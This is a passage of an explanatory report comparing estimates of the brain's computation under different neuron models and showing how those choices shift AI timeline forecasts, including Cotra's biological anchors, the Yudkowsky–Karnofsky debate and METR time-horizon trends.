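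Synaptic input would need three or four orders of magnitude more compute than updating the cell bodies if every connection needed arithmetic as often as every cell body, or if neurons fired hundreds of spikes a second. The difference is smaller if neurons fire at 1 Hz and the program does nothing for silent synapses. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations with 1 ms steps, gave Open Philanthropy the larger estimate because there are so many more connections than neurons.

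Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate shows how much this choice matters. According to Carlsmith, Sarpeshkar took the 1,200 FLOP that Izhikevich counted for one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and apparently applied them once per output spike. Carlsmith's own figure for the same model applies them every millisecond. Sarpeshkar assumed an average rate of 5 Hz, which gives these totals for 10^11 neurons:

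once per output spike: 10^11 × 5 × 1,200 = 6×10^14 FLOP/s

every millisecond: 10^11 × 1,000 × 1,200 = 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's method gives a total for firing decisions 200 times as large as Sarpeshkar's. The gap would be 1,000-fold at 1 Hz and 10,000-fold at 0.1 Hz, because only Sarpeshkar's total falls with the firing rate. The effect on a whole-brain estimate depends on what else the estimate includes. Sarpeshkar's synapses take 6×10^16 FLOP/s, so adding firing decisions raises the total by 1% with his method and triples it with Carlsmith's. If each spike through a synapse took only one FLOP, switching from Sarpeshkar's method to Carlsmith's would raise the total from 1.8×10^15 to 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s, or 67-fold (own arithmetic).

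Carlsmith describes Sarpeshkar's use of the Hodgkin-Huxley model as a lower bound, and it does omit the computation needed between spikes. A spike lasts about one millisecond, so a cell firing at 5 Hz spends 199 of every 200 ms not spiking. During that time its inputs push the voltage towards or away from the threshold, and a simulation has to track that voltage. It could use a leaky integrate-and-fire model at 5 FLOP per millisecond between spikes and the Hodgkin-Huxley model only during them. Each 200 ms period would then take about 2,200 FLOP, and 10^11 neurons would need 1.1×10^15 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). That is about twice Sarpeshkar's figure for firing decisions and about a hundredth of Carlsmith's. Whether such a hybrid would be good enough depends on what the ion channels do between spikes. Slow channels that make a cell adapt, for instance, would need an extra variable.

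### Computing spikes in batches

Paul Christiano's idea of calculating a neuron's spikes for several time steps at once is a compromise between the two methods. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, it definitely works in a network whose signals only travel forward. The program finds every spike of the first neurons, uses those to find every spike of the next ones, and so on.

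The brain is full of loops, so a neuron's spikes can change its own later inputs, but only after the time a spike takes to propagate. The program can therefore always wait at least that long between computations. If the delay were 5 ms, the program would compute 200 batches a second instead of 1,000 single steps. If a batch took no more arithmetic than one update, the neuron's own FLOPs would fall by a factor of five (own arithmetic), well short of the factor of 1,000 or more from computing once per output spike.

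The assumption about the arithmetic in a batch is also generous, since the program still has to find when within the 5 ms the voltage crossed the threshold. And batching the decisions doesn't reduce the 10,000 incoming spikes that a reference neuron has to add up each second, so its total can't fall below 10^4 FLOP/s unless one FLOP can account for several spikes.

Carlsmith's lowest estimates require something like batching. To stay below 10^13 FLOP/s, a model must use less than 100 FLOP/s on each neuron's firing decisions, which allows fewer than 100 decisions a second even at one FLOP each. He would have guessed that neurons need more frequent updates than that, but notes that Sarpeshkar and Christiano both seem to think less frequent updates are possible.

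### Updating silent synapses

A program can also update every synapse at every time step. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1 ms steps, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses a second. Carlsmith notes that various experts budget for updates at every time step by default.

The extra arithmetic from simulating a synapse continuously, instead of only while it is active, depends on how long it stays active after a spike. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for a response that lasts 20 ms, which is 2 FLOP per millisecond. At 5 Hz, the synapse is active a tenth of the time, so running the calculation continuously would take ten times as much computation, 4.8×10^17 instead of 4.8×10^16 FLOP/s. At 0.1 Hz, it would take 500 times as much (own arithmetic). Where synapses decay by the same linear law, a program can merge them and avoid nearly all of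 the extra arithmetic.

Learning is harder to simplify. Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that the learning rule he often uses combines the activity on both sides of a synapse with an error signal and takes three to five operations per synapse, and that the total depends on how often the program applies the rule. For 10^15 synapses, applying it whenever a spike arrives, at 1 Hz, would take 3×10^15 to 5×10^15 FLOP/s. Applying it every millisecond would take 3×10^18 to 5×10^18 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). Synaptic weights may change much more rarely than that, but Carlsmith warns that the variables that determine a change may still need frequent updates. If those variables interact in ways that have no simple solution between spikes, the biology itself would require updates at every step.

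Electrical synapses pass current directly from one cell into another, whether or not either cell spikes. Eliasmith says a modeller can treat one as a connection that updates at every step, and he doesn't expect electrical synapses to add much because they are uncommon. They would have to be quite uncommon for that to hold, because at one FLOP per millisecond, ten on each neuron would need 10^4 FLOP/s, as much as all 10,000 chemical synapses of the reference neuron (own arithmetic).

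### Changing one choice at a time

The baseline for the next table is 10^11 Izhikevich neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once a second, simulated in 1 ms steps with one FLOP per spike through a synapse. This baseline requires 2.3×10^15 FLOP/s. Each row changes one thing, except that the Hodgkin-Huxley and layer 5 rows also use their own time steps. All the arithmetic is this report's own.

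| Change | Total (FLOP/s) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at 0.1 Hz | 1.4×10^15 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 synapses per neuron | 1.4×10^15 | 0.6 |
| Firing at 10 Hz | 1.1×10^16 | 5 |
| Ten operations executed for each one counted | 2.3×10^16 | 10 |
| 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1.0×10^17 | 44 |
| 100 subunits per neuron | 1.1×10^17 | 49 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2×10^17 | 53 |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 1.0×10^18 | 440 |
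| Steps of 0.001 ms for the neurons | 1.3×10^18 | 570 |
| A full layer 5 tree for every neuron | 2.0×10^20 | 87,000 |

**Step length.** The 0.001 ms row comes from Hansel and colleagues (1998), whom Carlsmith cites. They found that standard numerical methods need very small time steps to reproduce how large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise. At 0.001 ms, even the leaky integrate-and-fire model would need 5×10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, about four times as much as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron at its usual step (own arithmetic).

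Part of the problem may be how standard programs record spikes. If a program places each spike at the end of the step in which the voltage crossed the threshold, the spike can be up to one step late. Small delays like this matter when many cells fire almost together. Estimating the crossing time within the step would take a few extra FLOPs and might allow much longer steps.

Eliasmith's simulations suggest that some tasks don't need such precision. SPAUN, which he described to Open Philanthropy, has 6.5 million model neurons and performs tasks in perception, pattern recognition and motor control. He typically uses 1 ms steps, and his integrate-and-fire networks can recognise numbers and predict sequences of them. The two results are compatible because Hansel's team tested whether a program solves a network's equations correctly, while Eliasmith tests whether a network performs its task. Eliasmith's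 test is closer to what a task-functional model needs, though SPAUN has less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

**Firing rate** has a large effect in a model that counts only spikes, where FLOPs rise in proportion to the rate, but little effect in a clock-driven model whose neurons take many FLOPs to update. For Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, raising the rate from 1 to 10 Hz adds only 7% to the total (own arithmetic).

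Carlsmith found that the simple estimates in the literature, which multiply synapses by firing rates, run from about 10^12 to 10^17, and he attributes the variation mainly to those two inputs. At the two ends of the range, the choice of units matters almost as much. Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 10^10 neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing 10 times a second, for a total of 10^14 bits a second. He divided this by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's word, to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. Nick Bostrom (1998) assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses carrying 100 signals a second. He multiplied by 5 bits per signal and counted each bit as an operation. The biological inputs differ by a factor of 500 and the treatment of bits by a factor of 320 (own arithmetic).

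**Compartments and subunits.** Using 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of 200 raises the estimate by 1.7 powers of ten. The last row of the table also assumes too many large dendritic trees. If only the 1.9×10^10 neurons of the neocortex had a tree like the layer 5 cell's, and all others were modelled as Izhikevich neurons, the total would fall from 2×10^20 to about 4×10^19 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). Even this is too high, because most neocortical cells are smaller than a large layer 5 cell.

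**Required accuracy.** Eliasmith says there is no "magical answer" to how accurately a model should predict spikes. Modellers choose a measure, fit their model to it and judge the model by it, so they learn little about features of the activity that the measure ignores. Better accuracy doesn't always require more FLOPs. He says simple models seem to have beaten complex ones in contests to predict spike trains, because a model with fewer parameters is less likely to fit the noise in its data.

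Making a neuron model more accurate may stop being useful beyond some point. Carlsmith cites a 2007 simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman in which changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains tolerate noise that shifts spikes all the time, so their performance probably doesn't depend on the exact pattern of spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argue that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so no emulation will follow the original brain exactly for long. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

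Barn owls locating a sound and salamander eyes encoding a picture are exceptions, because they use spike times precise to a millisecond or less. Modelling spikes that accurately can take many FLOPs. The small Branch-ELM predicts the simulated layer 5 cell's spikes much better than a fitted leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does, but takes about 170 times as many FLOPs (own arithmetic).

**Implementation.** The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Open Philanthropy that the computing power needed for a full Hodgkin-Huxley model depends heavily on the platform, programming language and integration method. Estimates based on supercomputer runs include the effects of all three. The 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when spikes arrived. According to Carlsmith, the team estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would need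 more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting the operations for Izhikevich neurons on the same schedule, as in the table's starting point, gives less than 1/400 of that (own arithmetic). Much of the difference is probably computing capacity that such programs leave idle. Dharmendra Modha, a member of the same team, separately gave a figure of 4×10^16 operations per second, but Carlsmith couldn't tell how he reached it.

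### Why the high values don't all multiply

Multiplying the largest factor for each choice overstates the worst case, because the choices aren't independent. Starting from the reference neuron's 10^15 FLOP/s, a firing rate of 10 Hz multiplies the total by 10, updating every synapse each millisecond by 1,000, and spending 100 FLOP per spike by 100, which gives 10^21 FLOP/s. But a program that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 10^18 updates a second whether the neurons fire at 1 Hz or 10 Hz, so the factor of 10 doesn't apply. The 100 FLOP were also meant to cover everything a spike sets off over many milliseconds, and each update covers only one millisecond, which takes about 2 FLOP going by Sarpeshkar's filter. The corrected total is 2×10^18 FLOP/s, 500 times lower (own arithmetic).

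Other modelling choices overlap too. A compartment model already calculates how each synapse's effect rises and decays, and a deep network trained to copy a neuron already covers its synapses, dendrites and firing. Adding a separate allowance for something the model already includes counts it twice.

The brain's energy supply limits the combination of synapse count and firing rate. A spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy, so Carlsmith suggests that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher firing rates. If one quantity is at the top of its range, the other is therefore less likely to be.

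Independent modelling choices are unlikely to all turn out high. If four independent factors are each uncertain by about tenfold in either direction, their product is uncertain by about a hundredfold, not ten-thousandfold (own arithmetic).

Some choices are correlated, though. If the brain depends on spike times precise to a fraction of a millisecond, a model needs short time steps, a time course for each synapse and probably a more realistic spike mechanism. If firing rates are enough, the model can drop all three and use something like a ReLU every 10 ms. Averaging over these choices as if they were independent would make the middle of the range look more certain than it is.

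### Unknown biology and bookkeeping

Counting the arithmetic in the detailed model directly would remove the 3.7 powers of ten that come from running times, without any new knowledge about neurons. The spread from Freitas's and Bostrom's treatment of bits and from the roadmap's double counting of its time step can also be removed without new knowledge about neurons. So can most of the 3.9 powers of ten between the convolutional network and the small Branch-ELM, since both networks copy the same cell about equally well.

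The number of synapses and the average firing rate are facts about the brain that better measurements could settle. They account for two of the eleven powers of ten in the spread, or three if an average rate of 10 Hz turns out to be possible.

The choice between updating on spikes and updating at every time step is partly about computing method and partly about biology. For a synapse with a fixed weight and a simple decay, both methods can describe the same behaviour, and using time steps just adds computation for silent synapses. For a synapse with many interacting variables, or a dendrite that can start its own spikes, a program may be unable to skip the steps between events. The Hodgkin-Huxley model's factor of 100 is mixed in a similar way. A shorter time step accounts for a factor of 10, and lookup tables could remove much of the rest, but whether a model needs ion channels to perform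 the brain's tasks is a biological question.

Most of the 3.2 powers of ten for the dendritic tree depend on whether a neuron in a working brain uses 200 separate voltages or whether a few subunits would be enough, which is still unknown. The direct count estimates the computation needed for 200 compartments fairly well, give or take a factor of ten for real code.

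## How far does the choice of neuron model move AI forecasts?

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s moves the dates in brain-based forecasts by roughly two to seven years, depending mostly on how fast the forecaster expects computing power to grow. Replacing simple point neurons with models of the full dendritic trees of layer 5 neurons raises the estimate about 100,000-fold, which can delay a forecast by nine to more than thirty years (own arithmetic). Forecasts that extend measured trends in AI performance don't use a brain estimate, so the choice of neuron model doesn't affect them.

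### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware to run each level of emulation in real time, assuming the trends of 2008 continued. They estimated that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers, and that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years.

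| Level | Processing, supercomputer trend | Processing, commodity trend | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 2033 | 2068 | 2019 |
| Metabolome | 2044 | 2087 | 2029 |
| Distribution of complexes | 2063 | 2119 | 2043 |
| Single molecules | 2111 | 2201 | 2069 |

Adding dendrites to the spiking network raises the roadmap's compute estimate by a factor of 10,000. Reaching the higher estimate takes another 14 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the commodity trend, or 3.5 and 6.5 years per factor of ten (own arithmetic). The date for sufficient memory stays at 2019 because the two models need nearly the same amount.

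Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. On the commodity trend, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which brings every commodity date forward by 19 years, in this case from 2068 to 2049.

The roadmap's two arithmetic errors also affect the dates. Recalculating both totals from their stated inputs moves the spiking network to about 2023 and electrophysiology to about 2030 on the supercomputer trend, so including dendrites delays the date by seven years instead of 14 (own arithmetic). That trend proved too optimistic. If it had held, $1 million would have bought 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, equivalent to 10,000 V100 processors at $100 each, far below their actual price.

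*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) treats the level of detail that emulation requires as one uncertainty among several. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times to get a range of outcomes. Sandberg's unknowns included computing requirements, funding, scanning technology and progress in neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation, if feasible at all, arrives before 2064. The runs with early arrivals tended to be those that required less detail, and computing power was more likely to be the limiting factor in runs where emulation arrived late.

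The technology that caused the delay varied between scenarios. When scanning is the last technology to arrive, a tenfold error in the FLOP/s estimate may not change the date, because the hardware is already fast enough. Sandberg also found that computing capacity could far exceed what an emulation needs.

### From one brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), concerns AI that performs tasks and isn't designed to copy a brain. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one with enough economic impact to raise world growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck.

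Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, the logarithmic midpoint of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. She multiplied it by ten because she expected the AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than brains. The AI model in her forecast therefore uses about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to do what a person does in one second.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass over an input, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, partly because Carlsmith estimated that a synapse receives a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. She settled on about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

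For the anchors based on neural networks, the cost of training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^α, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience each example takes. A model that learns to predict the next word needs about a second per example, while one that learns to carry out long projects may need months or years.

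A bigger brain estimate therefore raises training compute in two ways. Multiplying F by ten means each example takes ten times as much compute, and it also multiplies P by ten, which calls for 10^0.8 times as many examples. The total rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic), which Cotra rounds to two.

She weighed six hypotheses, and the brain's FLOP/s enters them in different ways:

- The lifetime anchor (5% weight) multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, that a person takes to reach peak productivity. Cotra put the median 1,000 times higher, at about 10^27 FLOP.
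- Three neural-network anchors use the formula with short, medium and long horizons (20%, 30% and 15%). Their medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.
- The genome anchor (10%) keeps 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but fixes the parameters at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome.
- The evolution anchor (10%) adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.

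The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training needs even more than the evolution anchor implies.

### What one power of ten does to Cotra's dates

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Converting an error in FLOP into years requires a growth rate for effective compute, which combines how much computation developers can afford with how efficiently they use it. Cotra's forecast implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the rate measured since then is 10.7-fold, according to the same blog's later post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

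The table shows how far a tenfold change in the human brain's FLOP/s moves the date under each anchor. The last column uses only the roadmap's supercomputer trend and holds spending and algorithms constant. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Anchor | Change in training FLOP (powers of ten) | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Years from hardware prices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
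| Lifetime | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Neural network, any horizon | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Genome | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Evolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the neural-network anchors, raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, about the total for Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons, delays the forecast by six or seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected. Raising it to 2×10^20 FLOP/s, the direct count for layer 5 dendritic trees, delays the forecast by about 17 years at that rate and nine at the measured rate. Her overall median would move by less, because a fifth of her probability is on the evolution anchor and the case beyond it.

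Overestimating the brain's compute matters less than underestimating it. Cotra ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP, and gave less weight to those up to 10^27, because companies could already afford runs of that size and had not produced a transformative model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. A lower brain estimate would push more of each distribution into the excluded range, so the forecast dates would not move forward by the full amount.

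Someone who thinks that neurons need more detail should also raise the evolution anchor, unless the extra detail applies only to humans. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, with about 10^4 FLOP/s in its whole nervous system, the same as one reference neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. If each were a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron at 1.2×10^6 FLOP/s, the worm would need 3.6×10^8 FLOP/s, and the anchor would rise from 10^41 to about 4×10^45 FLOP (own arithmetic).

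Other inputs to Cotra's forecast are at least as uncertain as the neuron model. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Moving from short to long horizons adds seven powers of ten to the training compute, as much as an error of almost four powers of ten in the brain's FLOP/s would (own arithmetic). Her allowance for the inefficiency of AI designs, which she based partly on how human technologies compare with natural ones, is also open to doubt. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that comparisons such as the one between dialysis machines and kidneys have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

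### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor gives the most direct comparison between neuron models and real training runs. The largest runs used about 5×10^26 FLOP as of September 2025, according to published estimates. The table compares a run of that size with several brain totals in FLOP/s, each multiplied by 10^9 seconds (own arithmetic).

| Basis for the brain total | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Size of the AI run by comparison |
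|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times larger |
| Reference neurons | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times larger |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons | about 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times larger |
| Layer 5 trees, direct count | 2×10^20 | 2×10^29 | 400 times smaller |
| Convolutional copies of the layer 5 cell | about 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times smaller |

Depending on the neuron model, AI developers have either far exceeded the computation in a human upbringing or fallen far short of it. This disagreement may not last long, because the compute available for training is growing 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 2×10^27 FLOP by September 2026 and would pass 10^30 around 2031 (own arithmetic).

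Training runs much larger than 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for a child to become a capable adult, haven't produced an AI with all of an adult's abilities. This could be because neurons do more than point-neuron models allow, but it could equally be because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. Cotra notes that the language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with knowledge built in by evolution, such as a rough sense of how objects behave.

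GPT-3's training took about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in a lifetime. That is 10^12 FLOP per subjective second if spread over the 10^11 seconds that Cotra gives for reading its training text, or a thousandth of her figure for the brain (own arithmetic). The totals are similar because GPT-3 is a much smaller system that had a hundred times as much experience, so their similarity is not evidence about what a neuron does.

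The comparison is more useful for judging what prevents human-level AI. If the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less, developers already have as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime, so they must lack better methods, data or designs. If it needs 10^21 FLOP/s, they may still lack enough computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computation, whichever neuron model they use. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing power, but they have no graph of the other two factors, and the brain doesn't supply one because evolution built it by very different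 methods.

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy is with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He expects the same to be true of computation, and thinks comparing brains and AI systems on computation looks reasonable only because we know so little about how brains or future AI systems use it.

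He is also confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons are slow, usually firing at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in sequence with fewer operations. He accepts that copying a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitters in detail, but sees no reason to think intelligence requires it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast shows how little the choice of neuron model may matter. In 1988 he estimated the brain at 10^13 operations a second, based on what the retina does, and projected human-level AI for about 2010. In Yudkowsky's retelling, two tenfold errors would shift that date by about seven years. Carlsmith's high-end estimate of 10^17 would have moved it only to 2024 (own arithmetic).

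In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, treats Cotra's dates as a soft upper bound. He argues that once developers can afford to train a very large model by brute force, someone will probably do so or find a cheaper method, so a new approach to AI would only bring the date forward. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still finds it useful.

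Karnofsky would take an energy forecast seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power, showed insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and began to succeed at vision and speech just as their power use approached the brain's. He thinks roughly this pattern holds for computation, which makes it a better basis for forecasts than power use.

Yudkowsky had already objected that an upper bound assumes the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design with 2021 training techniques would level off not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work. Later events favour Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten found in February 2026 that scaling had mostly held and no new paradigm had replaced it, though it also credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting AI well before 2050.

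If the estimate is an upper bound, a neuron model that is too detailed makes the forecast later but not wrong. A model that is too simple is riskier, because computing power could reach the estimate and still not be enough.

### Forecasts in 2026

Cotra's forecast depended far more on the growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's compute. John Crox compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of her model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 3.0. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* agree fairly well with the higher rate, with the training compute needed for a given performance halving every six to eight months.

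An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the neuron model. Over a decade, the difference between annual growth factors of 1.3 and 3.0 adds up to 3.6 powers of ten of effective compute, the same effect as a hundredfold error in the brain's FLOP/s under the neural-network anchors (own arithmetic). When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten also reports that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

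Forecasts derived from Cotra's still use brain compute as the target that growing computation has to reach. At the measured growth rate, a brain figure ten times higher would delay Crox's 2030 date by about two years, and one a million times higher would delay it by about ten (this report's own arithmetic).

Other forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests these systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best systems had already reached that length. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

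The AI Futures team, to which Kokotajlo belongs, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. Going from 16 hours to a month of work, about 170 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, or around 14 months at that pace (own arithmetic). The estimate could easily be wrong, since the trend may not hold and METR's tasks are tidier than real work. But it doesn't use a neuron model, so replacing a point neuron with a full dendritic tree would not change the date.
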